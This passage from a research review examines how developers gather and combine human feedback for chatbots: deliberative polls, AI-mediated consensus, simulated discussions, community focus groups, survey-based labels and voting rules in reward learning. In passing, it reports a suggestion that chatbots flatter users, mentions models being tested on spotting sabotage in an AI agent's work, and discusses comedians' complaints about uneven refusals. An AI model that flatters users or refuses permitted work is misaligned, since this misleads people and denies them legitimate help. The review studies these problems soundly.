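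Chang and colleagues consider the results representative of each country's population, but the participants were self-selected. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people from its opt-in panels, and only a third were interested in taking part. Of the 3,974 people invited, 39% completed the process. The researchers weighted the results by age, gender and education, but this can't fully correct for differences between people who are willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots and people who aren't. Comparing participants with the control group can't reveal this bias either, because the control group came from the same pool of interested people.

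The organisers' wording may also have affected participants' answers. The proposals on past conversations mentioned offering "the best user experience", so they stated the benefit but left the harm to privacy to the briefing. Participants still turned against the first proposal. The share who thought AI had a positive impact also rose by 4 to 9 points in each country. Learning more might explain this, but so might the involvement of a chatbot maker, which helped to run the event. Hewitt and colleagues, who defend deliberative polls, accept that nobody can select briefing materials from a neutral standpoint. Organisers could measure the effect of the briefing by giving half the groups one written by the company's critics.

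### Are people more accurate after discussion?

Participants in Meta's forum learned some facts. The share who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in Germany, Spain and the United States, and by 7 in Brazil. But the briefing materials defined the term, so participants could have learned it without any discussion.

The evidence for discussion is stronger in experiments where the questions have known answers. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, review earlier studies, including some of their own, in which people estimated quantities such as the number of countries in the Southern Hemisphere. When small groups discussed a question and agreed on an estimate, the average of the groups' answers was more accurate than the average of many people answering alone. Other researchers have found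 that people who see one another's answers sometimes copy one another and do worse.

Discussion also helps with a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. People see four cards and a rule, such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other", and must say which cards to turn over to test it. The right choice is the cards showing a vowel or an odd number, but most people get it wrong. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) analysed 100 groups that had discussed the puzzle by text. The share of people with the right answer rose from 11% before discussion to 33% after. By the strictest count, 24 groups ended in full agreement, but 13 of them agreed on a wrong answer, so a developer could not have relied on unanimity as a sign of quality.

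None of this shows whether people benefit from the conversation itself or from the arguments they hear in it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic airliners. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one side, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

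Other participants read a debate and then discussed it in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator who encouraged everyone to speak. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading the debate, and was 62.2% after the discussion. The researchers calculated that if the groups had voted after reading instead of discussing the debate, accuracy would have been 62.5% with majority voting and 65.3% with votes weighted by each person's confidence.

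These results suggest that a developer could show annotators the best case for each answer, let them judge alone, and combine their votes, which would be much cheaper than a weekend of discussion. But the conversations lasted only three to ten minutes, and participants had already read both sides, so they may have had little left to say. The 57.6% score is also modest, since guessing would have scored about 50%. On a question like the mother's, people contribute experiences that an AI debater may not think of, and there is no answer key for checking whether those experiences improved the result.

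### Are opinions steadier after discussion?

Wu's choice-blindness experiment left open whether annotators would hold their judgments more firmly after talking them over.

An experiment at Google DeepMind gives an idea of how much opinions fluctuate without discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 1,173 Americans read a short, neutral text about one of three disputed policies, such as police use of live facial recognition, and rate their support on a seven-point scale. For the next seven minutes, some participants talked to a chatbot that asked questions about their views without arguing for a side. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then rated the policy again before joining a text discussion in groups of three.

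Among people who watched a video unrelated to the policy, 17.4% gave a different rating from the one they had given a few minutes earlier, compared with 23.0% of people who had written answers and 30.1% of people who had talked to the chatbot. More than half of the changes in the chatbot group could therefore be the ordinary variation that occurs when people rate the same thing twice. By the end of the discussion, all three groups had moved about the same distance from their first ratings, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on average. The chatbot seems to have made people reconsider earlier without making them change their minds more overall.

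Preparing with the chatbot also seems to have improved the conversations. A language model scored each message on qualities such as how well people justified their views and how respectfully they treated counterarguments. About 62% of the groups that prepared with the chatbot scored above the median control group, an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start, and groups without opposing views did about equally well however they prepared.

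The same model, Google's Gemma 4, was both the chatbot and the judge, so it may have rewarded phrases that participants had picked up from it. The researchers checked its scores against those of another Google model and against human ratings of 108 messages, and found good agreement. They didn't measure whether better conversations produced better opinions.

Chang and colleagues point out that unchanged opinions in Meta's forum are also informative, because participants kept them after hearing opposing arguments. In Germany, for example, support for limiting chatbots to friendly companionship was 78% before and after. But an average can stay the same while individuals switch in both directions, and the published figures come from one survey before the weekend and one after. To show that discussion makes opinions steadier, researchers would need to question the same people again later, ideally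 alongside a group that hadn't discussed anything. If 17% of undiscussed opinions change within minutes, a steadying effect would mean that discussed opinions change less often than that.

### Can people who disagree accept the result?

People in a deliberative poll vote on proposals that the organisers wrote, whereas the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps a group write its own. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described the system in *Science* in 2024.

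Participants first write their opinions on a question. As *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) explains, a language model then drafts several possible group statements, and a reward model predicts how each participant would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick one draft. Participants write critiques of that draft, and the system revises it to take the critiques into account.

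Suppose a group is asked whether a chatbot should take sides when a parent and a teenager argue about values. One draft says it should back the parent, another says it should stay neutral, and a third says it should help them talk and give an opinion only if asked. The system might predict that some people would rank the first draft highest and others the second, but that nearly everyone would rank the third first or second. If the third draft wins and a participant objects that a teenager might be in danger at home, the revision can add an exception.

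In a large British study, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators a little over 56% of the time (*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, 2026). *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) summarises the study's other results. Statements revised after critiques won more approval than the first versions, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort participants had put in. Groups were also less divided at the end than at the start. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minority opinions more than their proportional share. People would disagree about whether this extra weight is a flaw or the reason to ask for critiques.

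People submit their views to the machine in writing, so nobody can dominate by talking, as someone could in a meeting. The machine can also process far more opinions than a human mediator could. But it doesn't give participants any information, so it works best when they already understand the issue.

Its critics mostly object to its aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes three criticisms. Volpe argues that designing a system to maximise agreement rests on a misreading of Habermas, who did not think that deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the target and the voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also warn that treating political conflict as a technical problem takes the politics out of it. Developers have a more practical reason to worry about maximising agreement. Almost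 anyone could endorse the statement "parents and children should listen to each other", but training a model on it would not help the model choose between two answers.

### Talking to a chatbot instead of to opponents

*DeliberationBench* shows that people may lose something when they discuss an issue without meeting anyone who disagrees. Hewitt and colleagues used deliberative polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence users' opinions. They argue that if a chatbot moves people in the same direction as balanced briefing and discussion do, this is some reason to think its influence is benign.

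The study used 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, including the US part of Meta's forum, and recruited 4,088 people online. Each person got a topic, such as tax reform or humanlike chatbots, and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of participants discussed the topic with their model for about ten minutes on average. The rest talked to their model about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

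Across the proposals, the average shifts after a conversation with a chatbot correlated with the shifts in the original polls, both for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for the ones about chatbots (p = 0.01). People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar effects. The result fits Carro and colleagues' finding that people can get much of the benefit of a discussion from reading the arguments.

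But the chats didn't bring people's opinions closer together. In the polls, the standard deviation of opinions, a measure of how spread out they are, had fallen by 0.13 on average. After the chats, it rose by 0.11 for the political proposals and 0.10 for the chatbot ones. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed in the chats.

The increase in spread was statistically significant when Hewitt and colleagues compared opinions before and after the chats, but the difference from the travel group was not (p = 0.07), so chatting about the topic may not have caused it. It is safer to conclude that the chats didn't reproduce the narrowing seen in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than a political opponent would, though they didn't test this. In the experiment by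 Li and colleagues, strangers' opinions did move closer together, even in the groups that had only watched a video first. The distance between the most extreme opinions in those groups shrank by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale during a short text discussion.

Moving closer together isn't always an improvement, as the groups that agreed on a wrong answer to the card puzzle show. The measured rate of agreement can also depend on who counts as part of the group. About a fifth of the people in those discussions never posted a message. The share of groups that reached full agreement is 24% if these people's last recorded answers count, and 57% if only people who posted count. Reports of consensus should therefore say what happened to the quiet members, who may have been unconvinced.

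### Can models stand in for the people?

Discussion takes a lot of people's time. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes sending AI representatives to deliberate for people, notes that an AI mediator speeds up the mediator's work but leaves participants with just as much to read and write. A developer could go further and simulate the whole discussion by giving each model the views of a real person and using whatever conclusion the models reach.

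Shao tested how well models simulate group discussion by replaying the 100 discussions of the card puzzle. For each participant, Shao gave a model that person's initial answer, then had the models discuss the puzzle in the same groups. To make the comparison fair, Shao looked separately at the 45 groups in which every human had spoken. Among these, 51% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85% of the groups simulated with a DeepSeek model in its ordinary chat mode and 96% of those simulated in its reasoning mode. Better logic alone doesn't explain the higher agreement. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", so that the models couldn't rely on remembering the puzzle, 99% of the reasoning-mode groups still agreed, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

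On a question of values, the simulation erred in the other direction, with the models' opinions converging less than people's had. Twenty students in a Japanese classroom, split into five groups, had discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. Before the class, the distance between the average answers of students who had looked for jobs and those who hadn't was 2.59. After they read about the issue and discussed it, the distance was 0.60. In two versions of the simulation, the models narrowed the gap only 34% and 35% as much as the students had, or 24% when Shao counted only from the point where the simulated discussion began. A third version, which kept reminding the models of their original opinions, reached 64%, but Shao ran each version only once and considers the ordering unstable.

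Twenty people are too few to show that models generally resist changing their answers about values, and Shao presents the classroom result as exploratory. The more useful finding is that simulated groups can either exaggerate or understate agreement. A developer could correct for an error that always went in the same direction, but one who doesn't know which error to expect on a new question still has to ask people.

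Two studies tested discussion among models rather than people and found that it can make their answers more accurate. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues put three small models from different companies into groups and asked them to agree on answers. The models estimated the number of discs in a jar, reviewed research papers, looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, and forecast football matches. In all four tasks, the agreed answer was more accurate than the average of the same models' separate answers. The researchers also tried groups of three copies of one model in two of the tasks, and discussion did not help in either. Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern with seven AI judges. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of different models, but not in panels of copies.

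A mixed panel might therefore produce better labels than a single model on questions with a checkable answer. Even on these questions, the best individual model beat the group in three of the four tasks that Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tried, although the best model varied by task. None of these tasks required the models to represent anyone, so a panel could become very good at spotting sabotage without learning anything about what parents want from a chatbot.

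### From a group's conclusion to a training signal

A deliberative poll gives a developer the percentages of participants for and against some general proposals, but training a reward model requires scores for particular answers. In Meta's forum, between 66% and 73% of participants in each country agreed that chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default. Someone still has to decide which answers are offensive, such as whether it is offensive to tell a mother that her daughter has a point.

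One solution is to have people compare answers after their discussion, so that their labels can be used directly in ordinary training. But discussion takes a lot of time. If the 1,545 people in Meta's forum each spent eight hours on it, the total would be 12,360 hours, enough to produce about 106,000 labels at the 419 seconds per choice that CH-Wang and colleagues measured. Using that much time to settle 38 proposals makes sense only if each proposal will guide a very large number of answers.

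For that reason, discussion is better suited to writing rules and rubrics than to labelling individual pairs. The company would write an agreed principle into its specification, and a model would apply it, but might not apply it as the group intended. The group could check by reviewing the trained model's answers and saying which ones match what they meant. The company can ignore the group's judgments, and who should have the final say is a separate question.

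Researchers could also test whether discussion affects the finished model by collecting labels from the same people before and after a discussion, training one model on each set, and having a new group of people compare the two models without knowing which is which. The experiments described here measured people's opinions or the accuracy of their answers, but none involved training a chatbot on the results.

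Small samples would limit even a good version of that test. With about 400 participants, a country's result has a margin of error of around five percentage points, and the real uncertainty is larger because people in the same discussion influence one another. If 400 people talk in groups of ten, and the final opinions within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the sample is only as informative as 400 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 210 independent people. The problem is much worse for minorities. About 2% of the American participants in Meta's forum, or roughly eight people, were non-binary. They may have known things about how chatbots treat non-binary users that nobody else in the sample knew, but with so few spread across the small groups, most would have been the only non-binary person in their discussion.

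## What do affected communities and outside critics notice that a general sample misses?

People from affected communities notice stereotypes, omissions and uneven refusals in answers that many annotators would mark as harmless. Most of the evidence comes from small discussion groups, and researchers have rarely trained a model on what those groups told them.

Small groups have little influence on aggregate preference labels. OpenAI hired 40 annotators for InstructGPT. A random team of that size has a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people would include about ten members of the group, but their labels would barely change the result. If the other 990 people split 60–40 in favour of answer A and all ten choose B, A's share falls from 60% to 59.4%, and the fitted reward gap between the answers falls from 0.41 to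 0.38.

A developer can recruit more people from the affected group, but they still can't convey what they know through a label. Someone who has used a wheelchair for twenty years may recognise a patronising story from its first line. A working comedian can often tell why a joke has stopped being funny.

### Different judges, different winners

Which model is rated best can depend on who does the rating. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 adults born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, saw up to four models' replies to their opening message, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

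PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the United States than overall. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences could be chance, because rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people, and some could arise because people talked about different things. But opinions still differed when people asked the same question, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

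The researchers then tested what would happen if a small panel chose one model for everybody. They drew panels at random, took each panel's highest-rated model, and checked how other people had rated it. Panels of 100 American men made worse choices for the whole American sample than mixed panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white Americans seemed to make better choices than mixed panels for the whole sample, but worse ones for people who weren't white. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white panels.

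The result shows that a minority can be worse off even when the average is good. These panels were choosing among finished models, so the result doesn't measure how much a model would change if different people labelled its training data.

### From a community's objections to a set of rules

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) looked for the reasons behind such differences. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, held eight online focus groups in the winter of 2022–23, two for each of four American communities: women (12 participants), Latina/o/x people (9), African Americans (11) and Southeast Asians (12).

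For each community, four experts on the abuse it faces listed themes of that abuse, such as the suggestion that Latina/o/x people are in the country illegally. A DeepMind model then wrote both sides of hundreds of conversations per theme, in which a user tries to provoke a bad answer and a chatbot gives one. The researchers picked six to ten conversations for each session, mostly borderline cases. Participants rated how appropriate each answer was on a seven-point scale, discussed the answer with a professional moderator, and rated it again. The first group from each community also said which themes were missing, and the researchers added these to the second group's conversations.

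Two researchers turned the objections into rules. When a participant said that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", they wrote a rule against being rude or judgemental to the user. They kept every rule that either of them found, and 38 remained after they merged the duplicates. Outside experts checked that the rules were faithful to what participants had said.

Participants in the discussions noticed problems that a search for insults would probably miss. In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate, and the chatbot says that five years of work have made him ineligible. One participant worried that an answer like this could put someone off higher education altogether. In another conversation, the chatbot attributes the shortage of African Americans in technology to their lack of access to computers. A participant called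 this "partly correct" and pointed out that state administrations don't provide the same services to black schools.

Bergman and colleagues compared the 38 rules with those that developers had written for Claude, for DeepMind's Sparrow and for Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into ten categories, sometimes putting one rule in several. The table gives each category's share of the total for eight of them:

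| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Honesty about being an AI and its abilities | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Respect for human rights | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Consideration for the user | 15.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Impartiality | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Helpfulness | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
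| Humility | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Factual accuracy | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |

Participants mostly wanted a chatbot that gives sources and context, admits uncertainty, and makes no assumptions about the user. Bergman and colleagues conjecture that people whose own accounts have often been dismissed may be especially alert to a chatbot that sounds too sure of itself.

The researchers had left out the most toxic answers, partly to spare participants, who therefore had little occasion to object to such answers. The low figure for avoiding harm doesn't mean that participants cared less about it. Developers' rules also have to cover subjects, such as weapons, that these conversations weren't designed to raise. The rules date from 2022 and 2023, and Anthropic, for one, has since replaced its own.

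A bigger gap in the study is that no group from the general public went through the same process. Almost everyone wants some of what participants asked for. In PRISM, people rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. The remarks about black schools and the discouraged engineer are better evidence for consulting particular communities, as is the Latina/o/x groups' rule against calling undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens".

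### Stereotypes in friendly language

Disabled people have found similar problems in answers that sound kind. For *I wouldn't say offensive but*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) held 19 online focus groups with 56 disabled adults. Each conversation with the chatbot began with a request such as "Tell me a story about a person with disabilities doing their job." Participants discussed the story and then questioned the chatbot themselves.

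They rarely called its answers toxic or plainly offensive, but they recognised stereotypes they had met in their own lives and in the media. These included able-bodied saviours and "inspiration porn", a critical term for stories that treat disabled people as inspiring simply for living their lives.

The researchers also sent participants a survey about answers from other groups' sessions. Three questions, taken from earlier work on toxicity, asked whether an answer was toxic, hateful or insulting. After a pilot in which people called answers stereotyped more often than toxic or hateful, the researchers added questions about stereotypes, misinformation and how well the answer represented disability. With only the first three questions, an annotator could have answered accurately and still rated a condescending story as harmless.

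That chatbot is long out of date, and the study isn't evidence about how today's models write, but the general problem persists. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), which compares disabled people's descriptions of themselves with models' portrayals, reports that recent research still finds bias in texts full of positive words. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reviews more serious harms, such as résumé screening by GPT models that penalised disability-related credentials. It also describes blind, autistic and other disabled people who use chatbots often and value them. For these users, making models avoid the subject of disability would be a poor remedy.

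The evidence is mixed on whether models can identify the problems that affected communities notice. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) compared how AI systems and 190 people rated comments for toxicity and ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. The AI systems gave lower toxicity ratings than disabled people did, and their explanations often made wrong assumptions or sounded judgemental. But in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), disabled participants agreed with GPT-4o's annotations of ableist language as much as with those of trained members of the disability community. The tasks were different, so the second result doesn't prove that models have improved, but it does suggest that a model can apply some of the community's knowledge once people have spelled out what to look for.

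### What comedians saw in refusals

People who practice a craft can also notice things that other users don't. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Love and colleagues (2024) ran three-hour workshops with 20 professional comedians, ten of them at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, filled in questionnaires, and discussed the results.

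The comedians found the chatbots useful for first drafts and structure, but mostly had to supply the jokes themselves. They gave the chatbots an average score of 54.6 on an index of how well a tool supports creative work, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. One comedian said that the more a piece of comedy is made to suit everybody, the less likely it is to be anyone's favourite. The same can happen to a model's writing when a developer trains the model towards the average annotator's taste.

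They also objected to refusals. One participant asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about respect and inclusion, while another found that the chatbot would write one from the perspective of a white man. A third said they couldn't use terms such as "white supremacy" and had to find another way to say the same thing. Annotators labeling harmfulness would probably mark each refusal as safe. Someone has to compare the two monologue requests to see the unfairness, but annotators normally judge answers to one prompt at a time.

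Ordinary users dislike refusals too, and in PRISM they gave significantly lower ratings to replies that refused to engage. The comedians also described who gets refused and explained why offensive language can have a purpose. Much comedy mocks powerful people or reclaims an insult that others have used against the speaker.

There is a case for the developers' filters, because whether a line mocks racists or repeats them depends on who is speaking, to whom and where. A chatbot can judge this only from the prompt. A tool that wrote anything a comedian might need would also write it for a bully. Some participants wanted control over the filters, which would help professionals, but the developer still wouldn't know who was asking.

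The sample was also unusual because all 20 comedians already used AI in their work. Mirowski and colleagues expected complaints about stereotypes, blandness, censorship and missing context, and asked about these subjects in the discussions, so the workshops can't show how common such complaints are. People who wrote in languages other than English even rated the chatbots more highly, which is the opposite of what the complaints seem to suggest. The complaints are about ChatGPT and Bard as they were in 2023.

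### Can existing surveys replace asking?

Social scientists have surveyed people about their values for decades, with much better samples than any of these studies had. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned some answers from the Integrated Values Survey into preference labels. The survey covers 156,658 people in 92 countries, and *PLURAL* used answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries.

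They kept only questions about how people ought to live and left out those about personal habits or the state of the world. They then gave a language model each person's answers, along with details such as age and sex. The model invented a situation in which someone asks a chatbot for advice, then wrote one answer that fit the person's values and a plausible one that didn't. This produced about 500,000 artificial preference labels.

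The survey asks, for example, which qualities are desirable in children, including independence and obedience. A choice of obedience might be turned into a preference label for answer B, which tells the mother that the household rule stands. But the person who made that choice never saw the mother's question. They might value obedience in general and still think a fourteen-year-old can decide what she eats.

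Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train separate versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for five countries. They tested these on 900 dilemmas from a different framework, which scores societies on nine dimensions such as assertiveness and planning for the future. The average distance between a model's scores and its country's fell by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). A language model scored the answers, and the countries' scores came from a survey of middle managers.

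The researchers also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare answers without knowing which model had written them. Evaluators chose the PLURAL-trained model over the original Llama model 72% of the time in India and 71% in Japan. In Brazil they chose it 58% of the time, which was too close to chance to count as a difference. Some evaluators instead compared the PLURAL-trained model with one trained on Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built from real annotators' choices. They chose the PLURAL-trained model 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil, and it had no clear advantage overall.

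This is a good result for data that required no new annotators, but the evaluators were asked which answer was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country, not which one they preferred. The researchers chose this wording because their small samples weren't representative, but it means a stereotyped answer could do well. They also used the 36 prompts on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, so the result would probably be weaker on everyday questions.

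Training also shrank the differences between countries. Models trained with DPO kept only about 18% of the variation between the real countries' scores, while those trained to imitate the preferred answers kept 30%. A minority making up 2% of a country would contribute only about two of the 100 people.

Surveys can also count people's opinions about a group without giving extra weight to the group's own views. If a respondent believed that men should have more right to a job than women, PLURAL includes advice defending that view. Agarwal and colleagues included such advice to avoid imposing their own values on the data, and they leave others to decide how a model should use it. A woman who has lost a job because of that belief might know something about it that the national average doesn't reflect.

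Survey answers may be more useful for checking a model. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), for instance, uses 2,088 questions from two international surveys to test how well models reproduce the spread of opinion in each country. But a survey only covers what someone thought to ask, and it is unlikely to include questions about scholarship advice or monologues that a model refused to write.

### One community, many voices

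None of the communities in these studies held a single view. The 56 disabled participants included 20 blind people, two deaf people and one non-verbal person, who may need quite different things from a chatbot. Gadiraju and colleagues note that some people prefer the phrase "people with disabilities" and others "disabled people", so a rule requiring either phrase would go against some people's preferences. Among the comedians, some wanted more black writers in the training data, while another doubted that a model could imitate a black comedian's voice without cultural appropriation.

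The STELA method can hide this kind of disagreement. Participants didn't have to agree on anything or write the rules, and one person's objection could become a rule for the whole community. This is a sensible way to collect possible problems, since only one person may know about a serious one, but a poor way to find out what most African Americans or most women want. A developer could use small groups to discover problems and then ask a larger sample from the same community how much each problem matters.

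Taking part is also a burden. Gadiraju and colleagues paid participants $450 for about three hours, partly because the chatbot might say something distressing. STELA's participants got $75 an hour and discussed milder material than the experts had described. Most feedback work pays far less. PRISM's participants, for example, earned £9 an hour. Fair pay doesn't remove the burden completely, because members of smaller communities will be asked to take part more often.

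A general-purpose model also affects a huge number of groups. Payments to STELA's participants came to $6,600 for four communities, so repeating it with 20 communities in each of 100 countries would cost about $3.3 million, before paying moderators, experts and translators. A large AI company could afford that. But at the same number of rules per community, the groups would produce 19,000 rules. Many would be duplicates, others would conflict, and someone would have to decide which ones to follow.

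The most serious weakness of the three discussion studies is that none of them trained a model on what participants said. Bergman and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether rules from communities prevent more harm than rules from developers. Researchers could find out by collecting one set of rules from affected communities and another from the same number of people from the general public. They could then train a model on each set and ask members of both groups to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the community members preferred the model trained on community rules and the others saw no difference, the case for consulting communities would be much stronger.

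### Participation in a particular use

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that people can contribute more to a particular use of a model than to the general model underneath it. In their view, attempts to influence the general model run into a "participatory ceiling", because companies decide what to do with the advice and have little incentive to share that power. The questions are also too abstract for people to use what they know. For example, a teacher asked whether a chatbot should value respect over clear intentions can only guess at the consequences, but she can say a lot about an AI tutor in her own classroom.

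One proposal would add two layers on top of the general model. The first would serve a whole field, such as medicine, and bodies like charities or unions would control its shared data, tests and rules. The second would be a specific tool in a specific place. For software that transcribes medical appointments, patient groups could pool recordings of different accents and dialects and list the errors that would do most harm. Each hospital could build on that work, and its patients and staff could decide whether they wanted the software at all.

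This answers part of the objection about numbers, because a hospital can identify the people its software will affect. It also lets participants say no, which nobody in the focus groups could do. But Suresh and colleagues developed the proposal through hypothetical cases, so it still needs to be tried in practice. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) moves in this direction with Samiksha, a method for testing healthcare chatbots. Community members help collect the test data and work with specialists to decide what the tests should cover and how to judge the answers. Unlike HealthBench, which drew on physicians for its criteria, Samiksha also uses the knowledge of people seeking care.

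A specialised tool still inherits faults from the model it runs on. If the general model refuses to write about Asian women, a comedy app built on it may refuse too. People also take all kinds of problems to general chatbots. A family charity could work with parents and teenagers to build a good advice service, which might take better account of a daughter's side in an argument with her mother. But the mother may just ask the chatbot already on her phone, and she will benefit from the charity's work there only if the company behind that chatbot chooses to use it.

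## How should conflicting feedback be combined?

Developers have no neutral way to combine conflicting feedback. Two reasonable rules can give different answers from the same votes, so choosing a rule partly means deciding whose wishes should count more.

A thousand people can write careful critiques, spend a weekend in discussion, and still disagree about what the mother owes her daughter. The developer still needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns their judgments into one result. Even with its detailed criteria, CoVal needed a formula for how much sixteen raters should count against one.

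### One set of votes, two winners

Suppose the mother could get answer A (hear her daughter out), answer B (the household rule stands) or a new answer, C, which suggests grounding the girl until she drops the subject. Of 100 people, 51 rank the answers A, B, C, and 49 rank them B, C, A.

Suppose 51 out of 100 people prefer answer A to both B and C, and the other 49 like A least. If they compare two answers at a time, A still beats both B and C by 51 to 49. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions, an option that wins every such comparison is called a Condorcet winner, so A is the Condorcet winner even though almost half the group likes it least.

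The Borda count, named after an 18th-century French mathematician, gives each person's first choice two points, the second choice one and the last choice none:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 people who rank A, B, C | 102 | 51 | 0 |
| 49 people who rank B, C, A | 0 | 98 | 49 |
| Total | 102 | 149 | 49 |

B wins easily because everyone ranks it first or second. A supporter of A could fairly object that most people prefer A to B, and that B wins only because C is on the list. Without C, each person would give one point to their favourite, and A would win 51–49. A supporter of B could reply that the full rankings contain useful information, since 49 people rank A last. But rankings are only a rough guide to strength of feeling, because the 51 may find B almost as bad as C.

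### Which rule does ordinary training follow?

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard reward learning can order answers the way the Borda count does, even though RLHF looks like majority voting because annotators vote on pairs of answers. The result concerns "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's labels but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. When annotators fall into two camps, the hidden context is which camp each annotator belongs to.

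In their version, an answer's Borda score is the average probability that a person prefers it to another answer. A scores 0.51, B scores (0.49 + 1)/2, or 0.745, and C scores 0.245. These are the points in the table divided by 200. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a 2026 survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, gives a short proof that rewards rank answers in the same order as Borda scores. When training minimizes the Bradley–Terry penalty, each answer's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual average, which is its Borda score. A higher reward means a higher predicted chance, so the answer with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward.

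Fitting the formula to the 100 rankings puts B's reward about 0.71 above A's, and C's about 0.80 below A's. The reward model therefore predicts that 67% of people prefer B to A, but only 49% do. With only one number per answer, it can't match all three comparisons, and everyone's preference for B over C pulls B's reward up.

The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes unlimited labels on pairs drawn uniformly at random. It also assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score, and that training includes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best solution. Real training differs from these assumptions in ways that can change which answer scores highest.

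One difference is that some answers come up more often than others, so an answer's score is its average against the answers annotators actually saw. In the example, B wins if C makes up more than 2% of the candidate answers, and A wins if C is rarer. A language model that produces C in many slightly different wordings could change the result without anyone changing their mind. The survey describes a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but a developer must still decide how similar two answers have to be to count as neighbours.

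Real reward models also can't score each answer independently, because the same parameters produce every score. Researchers have proved that, under this restriction, training can rank an answer below one that every annotator considers worse. In the example, that would mean scoring C above B. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before training, treating the minority's labels as noise. The reward model then learns only which option won each comparison. Because A won both of its comparisons, this step changes the advice from B to A.

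### How minorities lose

If 51 out of 100 people preferred one option and the other 49 ranked it last, majority voting would choose it by a margin of two people. If the same 51 people also won every other vote, the 49 would never get what they wanted.

Reinforcement learning can exaggerate a narrow majority. If there are only two answers, A and B, and 51% of raters prefer A, then A's reward is higher by ln(51/49), or about 0.04. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^(0.04/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the model began by writing each answer half the time and β is 0.02, it ends up writing A 88% of the time.

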